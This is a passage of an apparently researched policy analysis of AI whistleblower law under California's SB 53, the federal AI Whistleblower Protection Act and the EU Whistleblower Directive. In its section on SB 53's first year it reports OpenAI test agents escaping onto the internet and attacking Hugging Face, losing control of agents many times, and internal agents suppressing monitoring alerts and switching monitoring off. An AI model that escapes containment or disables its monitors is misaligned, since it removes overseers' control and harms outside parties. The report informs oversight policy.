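A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. In a typical case, the company dismisses her a month after her report and says her work was poor. She must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her for legitimate reasons anyway. This demanding standard helps her a good deal because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

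She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct will deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. A few months away from the industry can leave a researcher out of date, so a quick order may matter more to her than a payment years later. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. General California law offers similar remedies to other employees who report lawbreaking. Unlike the SEC's programme, SB 53 offers no financial reward.

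The state's penalties are small. Only the Attorney General can seek the fine of up to $1 million, which applies if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or ignores its framework. That fine does not cover retaliation, for which the Institute for Law & AI puts the state's maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. A company that skips a test required by its framework and then fires the person who reported it could therefore face a fine 100 times larger for skipping the test than for the firing. The employee's own lawsuit is the greater deterrent, particularly if she lost as much equity as Kokotajlo put at risk, because her damages could run to millions of dollars.

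### Who can see the report

SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's Public Records Act, so neither a journalist nor the developer can obtain one through a records request. The exemption does not mention reports that other employees make under section 1102.5, so keeping those confidential would depend on more general exceptions, such as the one for investigation files.

The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency. Before doing so, he must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list does not include risk to the employee, whose confidentiality is mentioned only in the rules for the Attorney General's annual summaries. Covered employees may also use the state's older hotline, but the law governing it requires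 officials to keep a caller's identity confidential only during their initial review. An employee who needs her identity to stay secret would be wise to leave her name out of the report.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a biosecurity specialist who is a covered employee expects an accident involving a new model to kill 40 people. SB 53 may still protect her if she reports the danger, because the definition covers a material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries would be enough. An accident that would most likely kill 40 people could also have a material chance of killing 60, and a careful specialist would put that range in her report. If she is confident that no more than 40 people could be hurt, SB 53 gives her no protection for a report of danger, and she would have to find a law that the company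 had broken. The Institute for Law & AI calls a threshold this high unprecedented and fears that it will discourage people who cannot calculate the toll.

Suppose the company hires a freelance tester to probe the same model for dangerous abilities, and she finds one. She may know more about the danger than anyone on the payroll, but both protections apply only to employees. If she has worked full-time for this one company for years, she could argue in court that she is an employee. Section 1102.5 may protect a tester employed by an outside evaluation firm from retaliation by that firm if she reports a violation, but SB 53 does not stop the developer from cancelling the firm's contract, and the firm knows this. Either tester can submit an incident to the Office of Emergency Services as a member of the public, at her own risk.

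The third case is an engineer whose job is to make models run faster. She discovers that the software that monitors the company's AI agents has been off for a week. Whether the law protects her depends on the company's framework, which she may never have read. If the company is a large developer and its framework promises continuous monitoring, she can report a violation. If the framework makes no such promise, she has found a danger but not a violation, and she is probably not a covered employee. She could tell a colleague on the safety team, who could then make a protected report, but telling the colleague might not itself be protected.

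The exclusion for lawful federal activity can also leave serious dangers outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer supplies a model to the armed forces for cyber operations without human approval, and a covered employee fears that the effects will spread to civilian hospitals. If the government's use is lawful, the risk from it is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if thousands could die. A danger that the company itself creates, for example by storing the model insecurely before delivery, is easier to report because it does not come from the government's activity. But SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, and the company might argue that a secrecy clause creates such a conflict. The federal statute for contractors' employees may help the employee, since her concern is directly about a government contract.

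### How the bill narrowed

SB 53's predecessor, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, had a simpler rule. According to the California Legislature's summary, it would have let any employee report to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would also have barred the developer's contractors and subcontractors from silencing or punishing their own staff. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice.

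In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues raised two questions about whistleblower protections. The first was whether to cover people other than employees, such as contractors, which they suggested might make companies more accountable. The second was whether to protect reports of more than lawbreaking. They pointed to cybersecurity, where "good faith" reporting of risks is an established idea. They offered both changes as options for legislators and did not draft a rule. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, in *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, welcomed the attention to the subject but thought the advice fell short of international best practice.

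The Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis. Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency duties in July, citing the experts' recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The May vote therefore did not cover most of what companies would object to. A draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that summer still protected contractors as well as employees.

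Late amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, dropped the independent audits, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also added the exemption for lawful federal activity, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

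The legislature followed the experts' advice more closely on what people could report than on who could report it. It gave people the right to report dangers that break no law, but only if they are covered employees, and it kept the "good faith" standard only for the internal channel.

### The dispute over the narrower text

Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments restricted eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is a fair description for contractors, because a contract tester who has heard that California protects AI whistleblowers could be badly misled. It is less fair for employees, since every employee of a large developer can now report a breach of the company's framework to the state, which was impossible when the "right to warn" letter appeared.

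In 2024, Lawrence Lessig complained that an employee has nothing to report when it is legal to be unsafe. SB 53 fixes this for covered employees who see a catastrophic risk. The problem remains for much of the workforce, including employees the law doesn't cover and covered employees who see a smaller danger, such as one that threatens 30 people.

The Institute for Law & AI also criticises SB 53 on grounds that would remain even if the law covered everyone. A company does not have to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger that has not yet caused an incident, so reporting it is left to individual employees. If an employee does report the danger and persuades the Attorney General that she is right, it is still unclear whether the state can make the company act. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and the Office of Emergency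 Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. No federal authority has established jurisdiction either.

The best argument for letting only covered employees report dangers is that they understand the risks, so officials with few technical staff would receive fewer mistaken reports. The Institute for Law & AI counts this as an advantage. But the same argument favours protecting contractors who test models, since they come to understand the models by testing them. It also doesn't justify a threshold of 50 casualties, because a specialist can judge a danger to 40 people as well as a danger to 60.

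Protecting company secrets is a weaker reason for leaving people out, since under SB 53 reports go only to officials and superiors. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on the experts' draft, describes whistleblower protections as "light-touch, innovation-friendly" measures. They put very little burden on a company unless it has something to hide or wants to punish someone, and protecting a few dozen contractors would probably not have changed that.

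The political defence of the law's narrow scope is stronger, because a narrow law protects more people than a broader bill that gets vetoed, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after the technology industry objected. In February 2026 Wiener described SB 53 as a good model for a national standard and took the companies' opposition as a sign that it was "actually doing something", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Federal preemption was a threat at the time, which might have made him less inclined to discuss the law's gaps.

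### The first year

As of December 2026, no employee report under SB 53, fine for violating it, or court ruling on its whistleblower provisions appears to be public. This is little evidence of how many people have used the law, because employees' reports are exempt from public records requests and the Attorney General's first annual summary is not due until 2027. That summary will contain only anonymised totals. The Office of Emergency Services will also start publishing similar totals for safety incidents in 2027.

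California seems to have been slow to set up its reporting system. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, reported that the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released the official system and was offering contact details in the meantime. It is unclear whether the finished system has since replaced them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) still listed getting enough information about serious incidents to the government as one of California's unfinished tasks.

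The largest test so far came from outside the whistleblower system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 covers similar conduct when the policies belong to a published framework and the statements concern catastrophic risk. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has found, according to CBS News' *California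 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The attack may not have been a critical safety incident. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The remaining criterion is deception of the developer, which counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. On the same reading, the company may have had no duty to report most of these events to the state. One later discovery looks closer to the definition. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI found that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

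If OpenAI's framework promised to prevent such events, an employee who knew about them could have reported a violation without having to argue about casualties. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, so investigators could have used the help. That autumn, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced one of those subpoenas and invited anyone with information to come forward. It directed them to his office's general reporting page and did not mention the protections in SB 53.

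Newsom has returned to the idea of independent checks on AI developers, which the legislature dropped in 2025. In September 2026 he signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors, though neither requires a developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Nine days later he ordered a group of experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. His order also raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier developers, where they might see some of what California now relies on employees to report.

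## The federal whistleblower bills

SB 53 does not cover contractors or dangers below its casualty threshold, and it may not help people who work outside California. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would go further on all three points. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements, introduced it as S. 1792 in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads the House version, H.R. 3460, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). Neither version has become law.

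### What people could report

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either

- a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI; or
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

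An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or above the state of the art. An engineer who found that any visitor to the office could copy a frontier model's weights could report it before anyone had copied them. For all of these categories, a whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that what she reports fits the definition.

The part about danger matters most for safety limits, because few of those limits are federal law. Its wording comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that courts have interpreted this standard for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The bill sets no minimum for casualties or damage.

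The bill also covers far more than frontier developers. Its definition of AI includes most machine-learning software, except common products with embedded AI, such as word processors. Its definition of employer includes almost any business that pays someone to work. A nurse could therefore use the bill to report that her hospital had ignored a dangerous fault in its diagnostic software.

A breach of state law does not count as an AI violation. A developer that skips a weapons test promised in its framework has probably broken SB 53, but an employee would have a federal claim only if the company had also broken federal law or failed to deal with a serious danger.

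### Who is covered

Section 2(6) of the bill covers employees and independent contractors, including former ones. A freelance tester, whom SB 53 leaves out, would therefore have a federal claim if the developer punished her for a report. Accounts of the bill differ on whether it covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with "extending protection to contractors as well as employees", which implies that the original did not. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) first describes the bill as a law for current and former employees, then includes contractors further down.

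Someone who works for an outside testing organisation would be less protected. The bill forbids that organisation from retaliating against her. But she is neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, so the developer could probably exclude her from future tests without breaking the law.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act once had a similar problem. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Department of Labor's narrow readings of the law led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law also protected contractors' employees.

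### Complaints and remedies

A person who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The bill borrows its procedure from an aviation whistleblower law and has the same burdens of proof as SB 53. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, and she has not delayed it in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

The six-year limit that Legal 500 and Gitau and colleagues describe applies, in the bill's text, to the court case. A whistleblower can sue only after complaining to the department, and the aviation law allows 90 days for that complaint. Someone who waited a year before complaining would probably lose her claim.

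A whistleblower who wins her case is entitled to her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. A researcher who spent a year out of a $400,000 job would receive $800,000 in back pay, before interest. The bill does not reward useful reports or fine employers. Gitau and colleagues want to add a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum would be $5 million, which is 500 times California's maximum state fine for retaliation.

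No contract or company policy could take these rights away. An employer also could not require a whistleblower to go to arbitration first, a private process that often keeps disputes out of public view.

| | SB 53 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest lawful danger covered | A risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | No minimum, but the danger must be substantial and specific |
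| Who may report it | Covered employees | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Recipients outside the company | California's Attorney General or a federal authority | Regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, and members or committees of Congress |
| First step after retaliation | A lawsuit | A complaint to the Department of Labor |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required at large developers | Not required |

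Both bills also protect reports to a superior or to certain colleagues with the power to fix the problem, but neither expressly protects a report to a newspaper.

### One danger under each proposal

In the earlier example, an engineer fears that a hacking test will escape through a flaw in its software and disable a nearby hospital. Suppose she expects at most 30 patients to be in danger, and her company's framework promises nothing about isolating such tests. Her manager knows about the flaw and is going ahead. SB 53 does not protect her, because the danger is too small and the company has not broken a promise.

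S. 1792 would probably protect her. She can name the flaw, the date and the hospital, and her manager has done nothing about the danger. She could safely write to her senator. Under SB 53, doing so might have left her unprotected even if the danger were larger. A letter to California's Attorney General would probably be protected too, because S. 1792 covers reports to law enforcement agencies and doesn't limit them to federal ones. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include state attorneys general explicitly.

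Her position is weaker if the manager does something, such as asking a colleague to watch the test, because the company could then argue that it had responded appropriately. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could use any response as a defence, even a cosmetic one, and that she would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. This somewhat overstates her burden, since she needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The wording also creates a problem when she first tells her manager about the flaw. The company has not yet had a chance to respond, so there may be no failure for her to report. A manager who fired her immediately could argue that the law did not protect her first warning, which is the one most likely to prevent harm. Deleting the words about an appropriate response, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would solve both problems.

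The result would presumably be the same under the amendment that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to those of S. 1792. Congress treats the defence bill as essential and passes it every year, so a provision inside it has a better chance of becoming law than a standalone bill.

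The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues say that "to an extent" it meets the usual standards for such laws, including a reasonable-belief test and a ban on forced arbitration. But they call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal and single it out for covering dangers that break no law. The engineer could not count on the draft's protections unless its final wording also covered such dangers.

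The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, is best known for the duties it would place on companies. Trahan has been revising it. Her new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new ones, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These duties would not by themselves stop the company from firing the engineer, and an incident report might come only after the test had gone wrong.

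A different addition to the FRONTIER Act could help the engineer more. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for language on containing AI systems after the attack on Hugging Face. If federal law required developers to isolate hacking tests, running one with a known flaw could be illegal. She could then report a violation under California's general whistleblower statute, which covers breaches of federal law, without having to argue about how many patients were at risk.

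### The gaps that supporters find

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to pass S. 1792 but find three gaps in it and in the related proposals. Sayidali and both coauthors also worked on Gitau and colleagues' analysis, so the two critiques are not independent. One coauthor, Koch, runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advises AI employees.

They argue first that the bills protect employees only after they report. A company could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but it could still make employees sign one that seemed to forbid such reports. They cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know this. They propose a version of the SEC's Rule 21F-17, the rule behind the complaint against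 OpenAI. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. Such a rule would substantially improve the bills, because a regulator could act on the contract alone, without waiting for an employee to risk her job.

The bills also leave out people the developer does not pay. Academics and volunteer testers often depend on accounts that the company can close under its terms of service, and it may do so when they find something embarrassing. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That would protect invited testers, but not a researcher who found the same fault through an ordinary customer account. Protecting everyone with an account would be difficult because companies need to be able to remove people who abuse their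 systems.

The remaining gap concerns equity. Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether the bills would stop a company from taking back a researcher's shares, and they propose a sentence that expressly defines this as retaliation. S. 1792 already forbids an employer to discriminate "in any other manner", including after the job ends, so the researcher would have a reasonable argument even without the new sentence. Compensation may be the harder problem, because a court could find the value of private shares too speculative to award damages. The proposed sentence should also cover exclusion from share sales, which OpenAI threatened too.

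Gitau and colleagues list several smaller changes. One would presume retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. Another would protect employees from threats to their immigration status, which matters to researchers who need a visa to stay in the country. A third would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, much as the "right to warn" signatories asked.

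### The case against the bills

Detailed public arguments against S. 1792 are hard to find. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that he saw no giveaway to industry in the bill and that "at most" it did not go far enough. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes the bill as better than SB 53 because it protects more people and more kinds of disclosure while respecting employers' legitimate interests.

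OnLabor acknowledges a trade-off with trade secrets, which the bill only partly resolves. Any member of Congress could receive a report, but the bill has no rules for how congressional offices should store details of a frontier model. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", and the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. If the engineer sent her senator some of the company's code to prove the flaw existed, the company might argue that her disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Congress could remove the doubt by extending that immunity and naming offices equipped to receive sensitive material.

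Critics are also likely to object to the bill's breadth. In September 2026, Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, objected to a separate bill that would have required advanced AI systems to have a "kill switch", warning that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). S. 1792 also covers companies that make those products, but it does not require them to build anything. An employer that does not punish people for reports risks little beyond the cost of defending against mistaken claims. The Department of Labor could find those claims hard to judge, because it would have to decide whether an engineer's fear about a new kind of system was reasonable.

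More seriously, the bill does not require anyone to investigate the danger. The department would deal with the retaliation, but the regulator or senator who received the engineer's report could ignore the report. By the time she won her job back, the test might already have disabled the hospital.

### How the bill stalled

S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee in May 2025. Later that year, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

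In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500, so the attempt did not succeed. Legal 500 names no objector and gives no reason, which leaves it unclear whether anyone opposed the protections, wanted changes or objected for an unrelated reason.

Grassley's attempt was separate from others that month. Paul objected to the kill-switch bill from John Kennedy, a fellow Republican. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat. These may be the two AI safety bills that *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counted as stopped by Republican senators. Neither objection shows who stopped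 Grassley. Wider bipartisan talks were also going badly. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint safety bill before the November elections.

It is also unclear whether the defence bill has kept the whistleblower amendment. A proposed amendment may not be adopted, and negotiators from the two chambers can drop a provision that one chamber has adopted. According to Lau and colleagues' November roundup, lawmakers were still trying to add chip export controls to the final text that month, so its contents were not yet settled.

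### What lapses in January 2027

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, including S. 1792, H.R. 3460 and the FRONTIER Act. Their sponsors could reintroduce the same text the next day, but the bills would get new numbers and start again in committee. The defence-bill amendment would survive only if the version Congress passed included it. The Great American AI Act would need sponsors to introduce it in the new Congress. None of these proposals is law yet, so nobody would lose an existing right.

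Democrats will control the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Grassley will therefore lose his committee chairmanship, but the Democrats who co-sponsored his bill could take it up. They would still need Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Donald Trump could veto whatever passed. Lau and colleagues note that he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September. A whistleblower bill with sponsors from both parties has a better chance than most AI legislation, particularly if it is part of a larger bill that the president wants to sign.

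### What preemption could do to SB 53

Congress could weaken California's protections by preempting, or overriding, state law, even if it never mentioned whistleblowers. S. 1792 itself poses little threat to them because it contains no clause that displaces state law and an employer can obey both statutes at once. An employee in California could use whichever law suited her report. The defence-bill amendment would probably work the same way if its terms are as close to S. 1792 as Sayidali and colleagues suggest.

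Trump's executive order of December 2025 is more hostile to state AI laws but has less legal force. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding funds from states that have them. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order "can't block states". He was right that it cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53's protections remain in force unless Congress overrides them, a court strikes them down or California gives them up under financial pressure.

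The FRONTIER Act is the proposal to watch. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* describes Obernolte and Trahan's work as a preemptive framework, which would replace at least some state rules with federal ones. Trahan's revised version would reportedly override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November. Her version would probably spare SB 53's protections for covered employees if they were stricter than anything in the federal act. If the act had no whistleblower rules, her version would be harder to apply, because a court would have nothing to compare SB 53's protections with. An express exception for state employment and whistleblower law would avoid this problem.

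Such an exception would not preserve everything that SB 53 gives employees. Section 1102.5 is not an AI law, so it would probably survive even broad preemption. But if Congress overrode SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks, without a similar replacement, employees might no longer be able to report a skipped weapons test as a violation under Section 1102.5.

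## Insider reporting in the European Union and in other US states

Congress could override California's whistleblower rules but not Europe's. The most important European law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety and privacy. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to health, safety or society, so an insider can report a developer that fails to do so.

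### How the directive came to cover AI

A single sentence in the AI Act applies the directive to "the reporting of infringements" of the act and to the protection of people who report them, according to *Article 87*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision.

The European Commission opened a reporting tool for AI insiders about eight months before this protection began. It warned them that they had no legal protection yet if they broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. The warning was slightly too broad. The directive already covered product safety, personal data and network security, so someone who also reported a breach of those rules might have had protection in 2025.

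A directive binds governments, not private companies, so each member state had to pass its own law by 17 December 2021. An employee in Dublin who loses her job would sue under Irish law. The guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some countries' laws fall short of the directive and that some may be slow to apply it to the AI Act. If a national law protects reports only on a fixed list of subjects, an employee might not know whether she is protected until the national parliament adds AI to the list.

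### Who can report, and what

SB 53 covers only employees, while the directive also covers self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and anyone who works under a developer's contractors or suppliers. Under the directive, former staff can report what they learned in the job, and job applicants can report what they learned during recruitment.

The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of a report, people who help the reporter in confidence, and any company the reporter owns or works for. It therefore forbids a developer from retaliating against an outside testing firm by cancelling its contract after one of its testers reports a breach. SB 53 does not forbid this, and the federal bill S. 1792 probably would not either.

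A reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers. She can report a suspicion, a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to hide one. She can also report conduct that complies with the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, such as running a required test in a way that could never find a problem.

However, the directive does not cover dangers that involve no breach of law. An engineer who fears that a hacking test will disable a nearby hospital and endanger 30 patients would have to connect that danger to a breach of the AI Act. The Act's duty to reduce systemic risks might be enough, but a danger to 30 patients may not count as systemic.

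### Internal, external and public routes

| Route | When a reporter may use it | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's internal channel, compulsory for companies with at least 50 workers | At any time | Acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within a further three months |
| National authority | At any time, even if she has not told her employer | Acknowledge the report within seven days, investigate it diligently and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases |
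| The public | Only under the conditions below | Nothing |

A reporter keeps her protection when she goes public if any one of these is true:

- She reported to an authority, which took no appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could do irreversible damage.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation.
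- She has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

This is close to the fallback that the "right to warn" signatories wanted and that SB 53 does not expressly provide. If the hacking test is next Tuesday, feedback with a three-month deadline could come too late. An engineer in Paris with reasonable grounds to think that the test breaches the AI Act could go straight to a newspaper.

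The directive lifts her duty of confidentiality, including for trade secrets, only where she reasonably believes that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. She could probably reveal that the company had ignored a flaw in its test machine, but she would struggle to justify publishing its training code. This limit partly answers Joshua Achiam's objection that the letter would let safety staff disclose dangerous information on their own judgement. However, she still decides first what is necessary, and a court can review her decision only afterwards.

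### Proving retaliation

In California, an employee who loses her job after making a report must first show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. Under the directive, she only has to prove that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". This presumption has no time limit, unlike the 90-day one that Gitau and colleagues propose for the federal bill. But the directive does not specify how convincing the company's proof must be, while SB 53 requires clear and convincing evidence.

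The EU directive's definition of retaliation includes bad references and informal blacklists across an industry. No contract can waive these protections, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not block a protected report. But the directive leaves the size of any fine to each country, gives no financial rewards and does not override rules on classified information.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

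An insider can report to a national authority or to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office launched its whistleblower tool in late November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a developer, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a reporter can write in any EU language, attach documents and withhold her name. Through a secure inbox, she can follow the progress of her report and answer the office's questions while staying anonymous. Investigators can therefore ask her what she meant, which they often can't do with anonymous tips. Details in the report could still reveal who she is, but the directive protects anonymous reporters whose employers later identify them.

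Members of the public have a separate channel, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires their names and contact details.

Someone who reports to the AI Office has the same legal protection as someone who reports to a national authority. The directive gives national authorities three months to reply, but it is less clear whether that deadline applies to the office. Someone who waited three months without an answer might therefore be unsure whether she could safely go public.

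The Commission does not appear to have published any figures on the tool's use. Member states must send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to national authorities, if they hold those statistics centrally, but the AI Office has no such duty.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. The chapter's examples include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true.

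Because these are only examples, a signatory could argue that other evidence shows its culture is healthy. An employee also could not sue her employer for breaking the code. But the wording on retaliation covers risks as well as breaches, and it applies wherever the person works.

### An engineer in San Francisco

Many of the people best placed to see a breach of the AI Act work in California. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco learns that her employer, a US company that sells its models in Europe, has skipped a risk assessment the act requires. She can report this through the AI Office's tool, since the Commission mentions no residence requirement. But if the company found out and fired her, she would have little legal protection.

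The directive does not address staff employed outside the EU. Its list of protected people is open-ended, so an employee of a San Francisco company could argue that it covers her. But it works through the laws of member states, which mostly govern jobs in their own territory. A California court would almost certainly apply California law to her dismissal, and an Irish court would struggle to make the company take her back.

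California law probably would not protect her report to Brussels either. SB 53 does not include foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports. Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations of American law to a government or law enforcement agency, and a European agency probably does not count. If the skipped assessment also broke a promise in the company's safety framework, she could send the same facts to California's Attorney General, and California law would protect that report. She would still have to show that the report to the Attorney General contributed to her dismissal, and the company might claim that it dismissed her only because of the report to Brussels.

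The company could also sue her for revealing its secrets. An American court would apply her contract and US trade-secret law, not the directive. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers confidential disclosures to federal, state and local officials but not to European ones. She would be safer describing the missing assessment than attaching internal documents.

In practice, her main protection is the tool's anonymity. If her employer signed the Code of Practice, she could also tell the AI Office that the employer had ignored the Code's wording on retaliation, but this would not get her job back.

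A colleague in the company's Dublin office would have much stronger protection. The directive covers information about other organisations a reporter deals with through work, so he could report what the American parent did and rely on Irish law to protect his job. The engineer could pass the facts to him, although California law might not protect her for doing so.

### Illinois: wider protection for ordinary employees

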